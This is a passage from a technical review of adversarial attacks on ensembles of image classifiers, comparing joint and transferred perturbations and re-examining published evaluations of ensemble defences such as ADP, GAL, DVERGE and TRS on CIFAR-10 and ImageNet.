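| Pixels that the attack lowers | Averaged score flips at | Majority vote flips at | All three members wrong at |
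|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.0176 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 6 to 20 | 0.0207 | 0.0133 | never |
| 14 to 20 | 0.0286 | 0.0286 | 0.0286 |

Lowering pixels 6 to 20 fools only members 1 and 2, which is enough to change the majority vote. Lowering only the seven pixels on which the members agree fools all three. No attack with a smaller budget can fool all three, because the weights of members 2 and 3 cancel on the first 13 pixels.

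At ε = 0.03, every single-member attack leaves at least one member right, yet a perturbation that fools all three exists.

### Four joint objectives

PGD works against an ensemble exactly as it does against one network, once the attacker has chosen a single quantity to raise. Let x′ be the altered image, p_m the probability that member m gives the correct class, z^(m) its logits and L_m its loss. The usual choices are

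$$\text{Averaged probabilities:}\quad -\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(x')\Big)$$

$$\text{Averaged logits:}\quad -\log\,\mathrm{softmax}_y\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m z^{(m)}(x')\Big)$$

$$\text{Averaged losses:}\quad \frac{1}{M}\sum_m L_m(x')$$

$$\text{Worst case:}\quad \min_m L_m(x')$$

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* credits the attack on averaged probabilities to Liu and colleagues. The worst-case objective raises the loss of whichever member currently has the smallest loss and so is furthest from failing.

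These objectives differ in which members the next step tries to fool. Suppose there are two classes, and partway through an attack three members give the correct class probabilities of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01. The table shows how much weight each objective puts on the gradient of each member's margin:

| Objective | Member at 0.99 | Member at 0.50 | Member at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 4% | 93% | 4% |
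| Averaged logits | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Averaged losses | 1% | 33% | 66% |
| Worst case | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging the losses puts two-thirds of the weight on the member that is already badly wrong and almost none on the one that is still confidently right, because the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat for such a member. Averaging the probabilities puts most of the weight on the undecided member, which makes sense if one more error will change the ensemble's answer.

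The worst-case objective is the natural choice for the all-member fooling rate, but the member with the smallest loss can change at every step, so the attack may alternate between two members and make little progress on either. The objective is also stricter than necessary against a majority vote. With five members, raising the third-highest loss is enough, because the correct label can't win a majority once three members are wrong.

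### How much more budget does a joint attack need?

For linear members there is an exact answer. Suppose a direct attack fools each of M members at the same ℓ2 distance d, their gradients have equal length, and the cosine between any two of them is ρ. The best joint perturbation follows the average of the gradients and fools all M at once. With a positive ρ, the budgets for the joint attack and for a transferred single-member attack are

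$$\varepsilon_{\text{joint}} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}}, \qquad\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{transfer}} = \frac{d}{\rho}$$

| Cosine between gradients | Transferred attack | Joint attack, 5 members | Joint attack, 12 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2d | 1.29d | 1.36d |
| 0.1 | 10d | 1.89d | 2.39d |
| 0.02 | 50d | 2.15d | 3.14d |
| 0 | never succeeds | 2.24d | 3.46d |

A cosine of 0.02 is typical of the ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues measured. If those networks were linear, a joint attack on five of them would need only about twice the direct budget, rather than 50 times. To win the vote, the attacker could target just three of the five, which would need 1.7 times the direct budget.

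Nearly orthogonal gradients protect an ensemble very well against an attack on one member but poorly against a joint attack. To rule out a shared perturbation at every budget, the gradients would have to cancel, which for five members requires an average pairwise cosine of −0.25. Charles and colleagues proved that some direction fools all accurate linear members trained on the same data, so the gradients of such members can't cancel.

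Deep networks are curved, so the formula is only a guide for them, but the 2026 benchmark shows a gap of the same kind. Its momentum attack on a ResNet-50 at 16/255 fooled Inception v3 on 37.4% of images, so all four convolutional networks in the test can have been wrong together on at most that share. When the attack used all four networks as sources, it fooled each of them on at least 99.4%. Adding up the few failures shows that all four were wrong on at least 98.8% of the images. (Both figures include any mistakes the networks would make without an attack.)

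### Twelve networks and ten networks

In the oldest comparison, attacking all members at once was only slightly more effective than attacking one. The ensemble of twelve maxout networks tested by Goodfellow and colleagues had an error rate of 91.1% under a joint attack at ε = 0.25, compared with 87.9% under a single-member attack. A lone maxout network had an error rate of 89.4%, so averaging twelve of them gave almost no protection.

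The gap was small because the budget was about four times the change per pixel that fooled Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers. If 0.25 is roughly 4d for a typical digit, a transferred attack works whenever the cosine is above 0.25, which is plausible for networks that share a design and a training set. If the cosine were 0.5, the two attacks would give different results only at budgets between 1.36d and 2d. Since d varies from digit to digit, the gap should be widest at some middle budget and disappear at very small ones, where both attacks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the ensemble only at 0.25.

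Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, found a wider gap with FGSM. They trained ensembles of ten small convolutional networks, averaged the members' probabilities, and attacked either one member or the average of all ten gradients. They also ran an eight-step version of PGD without a random start. These are the accuracies for members that differ only in their initial weights:

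| Dataset and attack | One network, attacked directly | Ensemble, single-member attack | Ensemble, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 37.9% | 61.0% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 17.8% | 45.4% | 33.0% |
| MNIST, eight steps, ε = 0.2 | 9.1% | 65.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, eight steps, ε = 0.02 | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |

With FGSM on MNIST, the joint attack beats the single-member attack by 16 points on the convolutional networks, compared with three points for the maxout networks, even though 0.3 is the larger budget. The convolutional networks were harder to fool, so 0.3 was a smaller multiple of d for them. This fits the expectation that the gap is wider at moderate strength. But each attack has only one budget per dataset, and FGSM and the eight-step attack never use the same budget, so the experiment can't show how the protection shrinks as ε grows.

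The last two rows are strange because an attacker with access to all ten networks did much worse than an attacker with access to one. Strauss and colleagues suggest that different members' gradients point towards different maxima and interfere with each other in later steps.

The step size probably made this worse. With eight steps of ε/8, every reversal leaves a pixel short of the full budget, and conflicting gradients cause more reversals. Averaging the members' loss gradients also gives most of the weight to members that are already wrong, as in the example with three probabilities.

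Whatever the cause, 88.8% can't be the ensemble's robust accuracy at that budget. An attacker who knows all ten members can also use the single-member attack, so the true figure is at most 65.2%. This weakens the support for one of the paper's main conclusions, that an ordinary ensemble withstands attack better than an adversarially trained network, because that comparison uses only the joint attack. With members trained on different random samples of CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy under the eight-step joint attack is 71.7%, compared with 31.1% for the adversarially trained network. The single-member attack lowers the ensemble's accuracy to 56.2%, which removes over a third of its advantage, and a joint attack that worked properly would remove more.

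The best of the four ensembles consisted of networks trained on slightly noisy images. Each of those networks was more robust by itself, with 30.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the direct eight-step attack, so at least part of the improvement comes from the individual networks.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

If an attack on one member rarely fools the rest, an ensemble could at least detect the attack from the disagreement between its members. For example, if four members output "dog" and one outputs "cat", the system gives no answer. Several proposed defences work this way.

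A joint attack removes the signal, because the attacker can make agreement part of the goal. An attack that pushes all five members towards "cat" produces a unanimous wrong answer, which looks exactly like an easy photograph of a cat. Disagreement gives a warning only at budgets too small for that. In the 20-pixel ensemble, flipping the vote takes 0.0133 and flipping all three members takes 0.0286, so a rule that rejects every split decision roughly doubles the attacker's budget. (It also creates a new target. An attacker who merely wants the system to refuse an image needs only 0.01.)

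He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on three defences that combine weaker ones. They used a minimum-distortion attack, adapted to each defence, on up to 100 images per dataset. It succeeded on every image for the first two defences in the table:

| Defence | Dataset | Average ℓ2 change, no defence | Average ℓ2 change, combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
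| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Generalist and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing, a defence by Xu and colleagues, runs one network on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the network's output probabilities for the three versions differ too much. To get past it, He and colleagues optimised the original and the smoothed copy together and kept only the results that also passed with reduced colours.

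On CIFAR-10, the altered images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for unaltered photographs. A detector based on disagreement would therefore have given the altered images lower suspicion scores, on average, than the unaltered ones.

On CIFAR-10, fooling the network defended only by colour reduction took an average change of 0.95, more than the 0.60 for the full system. An image that fools the full system normally has to fool the reduced-colour copy too, so the search against colour reduction alone must have missed smaller perturbations. Colour reduction rounds off small changes and leaves no gradient to follow, which makes the attack harder to run without making the network much safer.

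Abbasi and Gagné's generalist-and-specialists ensemble is closer to an ordinary ensemble. One classifier covers all ten digits, and twenty more each cover a subset, chosen according to which digits attacks tend to confuse. The confidence score is the share of classifiers that vote for the winning digit. He et al. attacked the ensemble by minimising the summed losses of all the classifiers that could output a chosen wrong digit. All of those classifiers then voted for that digit, giving the highest confidence the system allows.

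Fooling all members at once took 81% more distortion than fooling a single classifier. Part of that increase probably comes from the choice of target labels, since the single-classifier figure, 1.38, is also the figure reported for attacks that accept any wrong digit. When the target was a digit that the correct one is often mistaken for, the average distortion was 1.86.

The three detectors were never designed to work together. Each tries to recognise altered images, and the system rejects an image if any of them objects, so the attacker has to lower the highest of the three alarm scores. That is the worst-case objective again. He and colleagues also measured how often images that get past one detector get past the others:

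| Attack computed against | Gets past Gong | Gets past Metzen | Gets past Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

They attribute the combination's weakness to this transfer. That explanation fits Feinman's detector, since almost any attack on the other two also evades it. It's less convincing for Gong's and Metzen's detectors. Attacks on Gong's fail against Metzen's more than half the time, yet the joint attack still needed a change of only 0.18.

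### Joint attacks that fail for the wrong reasons

Robust accuracy measured with a joint attack can be high because the ensemble is robust or because the attack misses adversarial examples that exist. The attack can miss them when the members' gradients conflict or when members are saturated.

Suppose an ensemble sums its members' logits. Four members have a margin of 2, and the fifth, whose logits are very large, has a margin of 60. The gradient of the fifth member's loss is practically zero, so an attack on the averaged losses effectively targets only the other four. It lowers their margins to −5 each, but the total is still 60 − 20 = 40, so the ensemble's prediction stays correct and the ensemble looks robust, even though the fifth member may be just as vulnerable as the rest. Dividing the fifth member's logits by 30 before computing the loss would restore a usable gradient, and attacking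 the averaged margin directly would avoid the problem.

Gao, Yu and Xu, in *MORA* (2022), concluded that the strongest attacks of the time greatly overestimated the robustness of ensemble defences, partly because those ensembles are unusually hard for gradient-based attacks. Many such defences train their members to have different weaknesses, which makes the members' gradients especially likely to conflict. The paper's attack changes the weight it gives to each member. It lowered the robust accuracy of most of the ensemble defences examined to 0% or close to it on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of no more than 0.02 (about 5/255), and on CIFAR-100 with 0.01. The tests covered ensembles that combine their members by averaging probabilities, averaging logits or voting.

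A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each input and returns its answer, so the attacker can't know which network will respond. The ensemble's robust accuracy on an image is the probability of picking a member that still classifies it correctly after the attack. Testers had attacked these ensembles with the seemingly obvious method, PGD on the expected loss, which is the average of the members' losses weighted by their chances of selection.

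*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows why an attack on the average of the members can fail completely. Suppose an ensemble has two linear members with orthogonal gradients and uses each half the time. A direct attack on either member succeeds at distance d and halves the accuracy. The attack on the average needs a distance of 1.41d to reach either boundary. With a budget between d and 1.41d, it fools neither member, so a tester would measure an accuracy of 100% when the correct figure is 50%.

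Their attack, ARC, handles the members one at a time, starting with the likeliest to be selected:

1. Approximate the member as linear near the current image, and find the shortest way across its decision boundary.
2. Add enough of that direction to the current perturbation to fool the member, and scale the result back to the budget.
3. Keep the new perturbation if the expected accuracy doesn't rise, then go on to the next member.

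For an ensemble of linear binary classifiers that all classify an input correctly, ARC provably finds an allowed perturbation that fools at least one of them, if such a perturbation exists. PGD on the expected loss has no such guarantee.

They tested pairs of networks in which the first is adversarially trained and the second learns from attacks on the first:

| Ensemble and budget | First network alone, under PGD | Randomised pair, PGD on expected loss | Randomised pair, ARC |
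|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under PGD, adding the second network appeared to give an improvement of 11 to 15 points on these datasets. Under ARC, the pair was about five points worse than the first network alone, and on CIFAR-10 the best policy was never to select the second network.

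Running PGD with ten random restarts raised the expected loss further, but the measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 pair also rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%. The attacker doesn't care about expected loss itself, and a perturbation can raise it a lot by making one member extremely wrong without making a second one wrong at all.

A third experiment shows the difference between transfer and shared perturbations. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three ResNet-20s trained with DVERGE, a method meant to give members different weaknesses. Each network was fooled completely by its own PGD perturbations but kept about 87% accuracy on those computed from the others. At 8/255, the randomised ensemble kept 43.4% accuracy under PGD on the expected loss but 14.9% under ARC, so a single ARC perturbation per image made 85% of the members wrong on average.

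### A corrected evaluation, and a check on any other

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, builds an ensemble from the layers of a single network rather than from separate networks. It adds random noise to copies of an image at several resolutions, feeds them to the network, and attaches a classifier to each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores. It discounts any layer or class with an unusually high score, then takes, for instance, the third-highest value for each class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

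Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, retrained it from the released code, which gives slightly lower figures, and attacked 100 test images at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' logits | 32.6% | 22.2% |
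| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a margin-like loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| The better of this and a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from computing perturbations on a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then testing the resulting images on the real defence. CrossMax hid useful gradients but barely moved the decision boundary, so perturbations from the copy transferred well. They were more effective than perturbations computed on the defence itself.

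In the first version of this evaluation, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage mistakenly measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Perturbations could grow with every stage, up to 80/255, which is ten times the permitted size and nearly a third of the range from black to white. Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the final images to disk and test them with a separate program, so a mistake in the attack code can no longer go unnoticed.

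Plotting robust accuracy against ε helps check any such evaluation. The curve can never rise, because every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. It must also reach zero by ε = 1 on the 0–1 scale, where the attacker can replace a picture of a dog with any other picture, including a cat that every member classifies correctly. Even at ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic ensemble gives that grey image one label, so it can be right on only about 10% of CIFAR-10. If a measured curve levels off at 30%, the attack is failing, and its results at small budgets can't be trusted either.

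Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" with no limit on the perturbation produced images with recognisable features of the chosen class, so the optimisation worked for large perturbations. But the estimate of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was about 50 percentage points too high.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a more direct test. The tester gives the trained network a new final layer that guarantees a misclassified input near every original input, then runs the attack. The attack in the original evaluation found these misclassified inputs only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim about the defence.

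### Attacks tested on a member they did not use

An attacker may know some members of an ensemble but not all. The linear calculation extends to this case. If the attacker averages the gradients of k members, and every pair of gradients has a cosine of ρ, a held-out member fails at

$$\varepsilon_{\text{held-out}} = \frac{d}{\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

For a cosine of 0.1, that gives these budgets:

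| Members attacked | Budget that fools all of them | Budget that fools the held-out member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1d | 10d |
| 2 | 1.35d | 7.4d |
| 4 | 1.75d | 5.7d |
| 8 | 2.17d | 4.6d |
| 16 | 2.53d | 4.0d |
| No limit | 3.16d | 3.16d |

Averaging the members' gradients cancels what is specific to each one, and the first few members help most, as Chen and Vorobeychik found. The values in the two columns meet because a perturbation that has to fool very many members can use only what those members share, and the held-out member shares it too.

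The ensemble table in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* comes close to this design. It attacks four convolutional networks together at 16/255 for ten steps and tests the images on four vision transformers and several defences. The top row is the ordinary momentum attack on a ResNet-50 alone, from the same benchmark, and the averages cover the four transformers:

| Attack | Main idea | ViT | Average of four transformers | Adversarially trained network |
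|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | Momentum | 14.5% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| Four sources, plain average | Equal weights | 32.2% | 54.4% | 43.4% |
| SVRE | Evens out differences between gradients | 31.5% | 54.2% | 43.8% |
| AdaEA | Adapts the weight of each source | 32.1% | 54.1% | 43.5% |
| SMER | Learns the weights by reinforcement learning | 33.0% | 55.3% | 43.0% |
| CWA | Seeks flat regions that the sources share | 23.9% | 39.7% | 43.9% |
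| MBA | Samples many versions of a source's weights | 53.7% | 71.0% | 48.6% |

Attacks made with four sources succeed against the transformers more than twice as often as attacks made with one, even though none of the sources is a transformer. Some of that increase may come from adding a better source rather than from having more sources, since the top row uses only the ResNet-50.

Across all thirteen networks and defences in the benchmark, plain averaging with equal weights succeeds on 66.8% of images, compared with 66.2% for SVRE, 67.1% for AdaEA, 59.7% for CWA and 65.3% for SMER. Only AdaEA does better than plain averaging, by 0.3 percentage points, although the benchmark concludes that equal weights are suboptimal and that all four methods outperform them. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, 2024) introduced SMER and reported that it outperformed recent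 ensemble attacks by a significant margin. In the benchmark, SMER's advantage over plain averaging on the transformers is less than one percentage point.

MBA does clearly better without relying on reweighting. It draws many networks from a distribution around a trained one, so it can average far more than four gradients, which should help according to the linear calculation.

The best joint attack raised the adversarially trained network's error rate by only nine percentage points, from 39.7% under plain iterative FGSM. A held-out member's own robustness seems to affect transfer more than the number of other members the attacker knows.

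Keeping one member secret doesn't protect a five-member vote, because the attacker needs to fool only three. A secret member could still help detect attacks by disagreeing with the others, since the attacker can't optimise for its agreement. Under the plain joint attack, a secret ViT would have disagreed with the convolutional networks on roughly two-thirds of the images. But OPS, the strongest single-source attack in the benchmark, fooled the same ViT on 90.6% of images crafted using only a ResNet-50. When the ViT is also fooled, detection would depend on its wrong label differing from that of the convolutional networks.

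## Training members to be fooled by different perturbations

Ordinary training gives the members of an ensemble many of the same weaknesses, and several research groups have tried to reduce this overlap by changing the training. Suppose a direct attack fools each of three members at distance d, and training lowers the cosine between their gradients from 0.5 to 0. In the linear approximation, an attack on one member used to fool the others at 2d and now never does, while the distance needed for a joint attack on all three rises from 1.22d to 1.73d. Training for diversity can therefore make transfer almost disappear while increasing the distance needed for a joint attack by only 41%. To increase it further, training has to make the cosine negative or increase d.

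The four best-known methods are ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS. Most of the results below come from ensembles of ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10, which are small networks by current standards.

### Different scores on the wrong classes

A network that correctly labels a dog still gives small probabilities to "cat", "frog" and the other wrong classes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, reasoned that if members favour different wrong classes, a perturbation will have trouble pushing them all to the same mistake. They called their method adaptive diversity promoting (ADP).

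For each training image, ADP takes every member's probabilities for the wrong classes and scales them to a vector of length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix V, and the ensemble's diversity is

$$D = \det(V^\top V)$$

This is the square of the volume that the vectors span. It is 0 if two members divide their wrong-class probability in the same proportions, and 1 if no wrong class receives probability from more than one member. All the members train together to minimise

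$$\sum_m L_m \;-\; \alpha\,H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta \log D$$

where L_m is member m's cross-entropy loss and H(p̄) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is larger when the ensemble is less certain. Pang and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 0.5.

The entropy term is necessary because, without it, the best solution gives the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves no probability on the wrong classes for the diversity term to act on. With three members and ten classes, the formula implies that each member should give the correct class a probability of about 0.59 and divide the rest equally among three wrong classes that no other member uses. For a photograph of a dog, the first member might use "cat", "frog" and "horse", the second "bird", "deer" and "truck", and the third "plane", "car" and "ship".

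Pang and colleagues attacked ensembles of three ResNet-20s with ten steps of PGD. ADP raised accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at ε = 0.02. The entropy term alone produced most of this gain, with accuracies of 43.2% and 26.8%, although it also increased diversity as a side effect.

However, the attack was weak. It took ten steps of size ε/10, so a pixel's perturbation could not reach the full budget if any step reversed direction. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained their own ADP ensembles and attacked them with 50 steps of size ε/5 from five random starts. Accuracy was 9.3% at ε = 0.01 and 0.4% at ε = 0.02, compared with 1.1% and 0% for an ordinary ensemble. *TRS* reported a similar test with 1,000 steps, in which accuracy was 2.9% at ε = 0.01 and 0.0% at ε = 0.02.

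Yang and colleagues also found that eight ADP members kept 4.9% accuracy at an attack strength of 0.02 against an attacker with full access, but only 0.4% against perturbations transferred from ordinary ensembles. An attacker who knows more should not do worse, so they suspect that ADP hides useful gradients.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2020, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. *TRS* summarises their finding as ADP failing once an attack runs long enough to converge. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* objects to one of their attacks, which started from PGD images with a budget of 0.15, because PGD at that size, far beyond anything ADP had trained for, had already reduced accuracy to 0.1%. But this kind of attack normally starts from a misclassified image and then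 shrinks the perturbation, which weakens the objection.

The same study reran the attack from a start of 8/255 on a version of ADP that includes adversarial training. Even under this gentler test, ADP did not improve accuracy. A two-member ensemble trained with this version kept 37.3% accuracy, while the same architecture with adversarial training and no ADP kept 38.3%.

ADP also did little to stop transfer. At ε = 0.03, which is close to 8/255, Yang and colleagues found that 60% to 70% of the perturbations that fooled one member also fooled another. ADP's loss depends only on how the members divide their probabilities on training images. Without adversarial training, it does not require their decision boundaries to lie in different places.

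### Gradients that point apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed a more direct method in 2019. Their gradient alignment loss, GAL, penalises members whose input gradients point in similar directions. As *TRS* gives it, the added term is

$$\log \sum_{i<j} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x L_i,\, \nabla_x L_j)\big)$$

The exponential gives the most weight to the most closely aligned pair. For three members, the term is smallest when every pair has a cosine of −0.5. The three gradient directions then sum to zero, so no small step can raise all three losses at once. If the members were linear, no perturbation of any size could do so.

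In practice, the protection is much weaker. In the test by Yang and colleagues at ε = 0.03, more than 80% of perturbations transferred between two of the three GAL members. PGD on the whole ensemble reduced accuracy to 9.3% at ε = 0.01 and 0.3% at 0.02, almost the same as for ADP. Larger GAL ensembles did better against the weaker attack, with eight members keeping 38.8% accuracy at 0.01, but accuracy still fell to 0.9% at 0.03.

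This is probably because GAL controls the gradient at the training image, while transfer depends on how the networks behave further from it. *TRS* points out that two decision boundaries can be arbitrarily close even when the networks' gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. The earlier example of two margins with opposite ripples works the same way.

An experiment in *TRS* shows how misleading the gradient at the original image can be. An ensemble trained with only a penalty on the absolute cosine had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at 0.02, but 0.0% under 50 steps of PGD at half that budget. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which the training had altered.

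### Training against features the other members use

DVERGE, the method of Yang and colleagues, starts from the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations transfer when networks rely on the same fragile features. It tries to give each member different ones:

1. Train all the members in the ordinary way.
2. Pick two training images at random, say a dog and a cat.
3. For one member, use PGD to alter the dog within a budget ε until one of the member's hidden layers responds to it almost as it does to the cat. To a person, the result still looks like a dog.
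4. Train every other member to label the altered image "dog".
5. Repeat for each member in turn and for new pairs of images.

Let x_s be the dog, y_s its label and x the cat, and let h_j be the response of the chosen layer in member j. The altered image and the loss for member i are

$$x'_j = \arg\min_{\|z - x_s\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \|h_j(z) - h_j(x)\|_2^2, \qquad\qquad \sum_{j \neq i} L_i(x'_j,\, y_s)$$

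The second formula leaves out j = i, so no member trains on the altered images made from itself. Adversarial training makes a network give up the fragile features that attacks on it exploit. A DVERGE member can keep such features as long as the other members don't share them, so the ensemble loses little accuracy on unaltered images.

Transfer fell so far that, at ε = 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one member of a three-member ensemble also fooled another. The attack was strong, with 50 PGD steps and five random starts, and was tested on 1,000 images that every member had originally classified correctly. So when an attack fools the member it targets, both of the others still classify the image correctly at least 88% of the time.

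The result depends on the training budget and the number of members. With three members, raising the training budget from 0.03 to 0.07 lowered transfer from 8–10% to 3–6%. With five members, the same increase lowered transfer between most pairs, but 79% of perturbations from the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% transferred the other way. Yang and colleagues don't know why. They used a training budget of 0.05 for their main results with five and eight members.

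### What a joint attack leaves

Yang and colleagues also ran PGD on the averaged probabilities of each whole ensemble, again with 50 steps and five random starts. The table gives accuracy for three ResNet-20s on 1,000 test images, averaged over three training runs:

| Budget ε | Ordinary training | ADP | GAL | DVERGE | Adversarial training | DVERGE and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
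| No attack | 93.9% | 92.8% | 88.3% | 91.3% | 77.2% | 81.4% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 37.4% | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 10.2% | 59.2% | 59.1% |
| 0.03 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 48.2% | 44.1% |
| 0.04 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 36.1% | 30.4% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| 0.06 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 5.5% |

At ε = 0.03, attacks on a single DVERGE member rarely transfer to the others, but the joint attack leaves only 2.2% of images correctly classified. A test that attacks one network at a time, like the transfer test in *CEAR*, would not reveal this weakness.

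Adding members to a DVERGE ensemble helps, but accuracy still falls quickly as the perturbation budget grows. With eight members, accuracy is 56.5% at a budget of 0.01, 26.3% at 0.02, 10.7% at 0.03 and 2.8% at 0.04. With three members, it already falls to about 10% at 0.02.

DVERGE does better against attackers who can't see the members and have to compute perturbations on networks of their own. Yang and colleagues made 30 attempts per image, using three separate ensembles, several attacks and two losses, and counted the image as correct only if the target withstood all 30. These are the accuracies at 0.03:

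| What the attacker has | 3 members | 5 members | 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensembles | 51.0% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| Other ensembles trained with DVERGE | 23.8% | 26.7% | 32.0% |
| The ensemble itself | 2.2% | 5.2% | 10.7% |

About half of the protection disappears if the attacker knows which training method the defender used. Training a three-member DVERGE ensemble took 10.5 hours on one graphics card, so most attackers could easily train their own. Different DVERGE ensembles evidently share many features, even though the members within each ensemble share few.

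### Smoothness and a bound on transfer

The method in *TRS* addresses the weakness of GAL by also limiting how much the members' gradients can change nearby. For each pair of members, it adds two penalties to the ordinary losses:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla_x L_i, \nabla_x L_j)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \leq r} \Big(\|\nabla_{\hat x} L_i\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat x} L_j\|_2\Big)$$

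The first penalty is lowest when the gradients are orthogonal. GAL rewards opposite gradients even more than orthogonal ones, but when gradients are opposite, any change that helps one member hurts the other. The second penalty uses PGD to find the point within distance r of the image where the gradients are longest, then shortens them there. If gradients stay short throughout a region, the loss can't rise much anywhere in it.

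The method rests on a theorem. Suppose an attack computes perturbations of ℓ2 length at most ε. The share of images that two networks both get right before the attack and both get wrong after it is at most

$$\frac{\xi_i + \xi_j}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\Big(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big) - \beta \varepsilon^2}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ is a network's average loss on unaltered images, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network has for a wrong label on any image. B is the greatest length of either gradient, β is the greatest rate at which a gradient changes from point to point, and S is the largest cosine between the two gradients.

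The square root comes from geometry. One perturbation can't point along two gradients that are far apart, and the best compromise lies halfway between them. If the gradients are orthogonal, the compromise is 45 degrees from each, so it has 71% of the effect on each network that a perturbation aimed at that network alone would have.

Some invented values show which term matters most. Let the two average losses add up to 0.1, and let ℓ_min be 1:

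| Budget ε | Largest cosine S | Gradient length B | Rate of change β | Bound on shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | no guarantee |

Making the gradients orthogonal instead of parallel improves the bound less than halving their length does. Orthogonal gradients guarantee very little if the networks curve sharply, and at a budget of 0.5 the bound fails even for fairly smooth networks.

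The proof uses only the length of the perturbation, not how the attacker found it, so the bound also covers joint attacks. But B, β and S are the worst values over all possible inputs, while training penalises them only near the training images. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the method but doesn't certify any trained ensemble.

The experiments used three ResNet-20s and the same PGD settings as Yang and colleagues:

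| Joint PGD on CIFAR-10 | DVERGE, 0.01 | TRS, 0.01 | DVERGE, 0.02 | TRS, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 37.1% | 50.5% | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| 500 steps | 35.8% | 50.3% | 9.0% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 steps | 35.7% | 50.2% | 8.8% | 14.5% |

The extra steps made little difference, so the results don't depend on stopping the attack early. On CIFAR-100, TRS kept 23.0% accuracy at 0.01 and 5.3% at 0.02, roughly twice as much as DVERGE. But TRS was less accurate than DVERGE on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, at 86.7% compared with 91.9%, and took almost four times as long to train.

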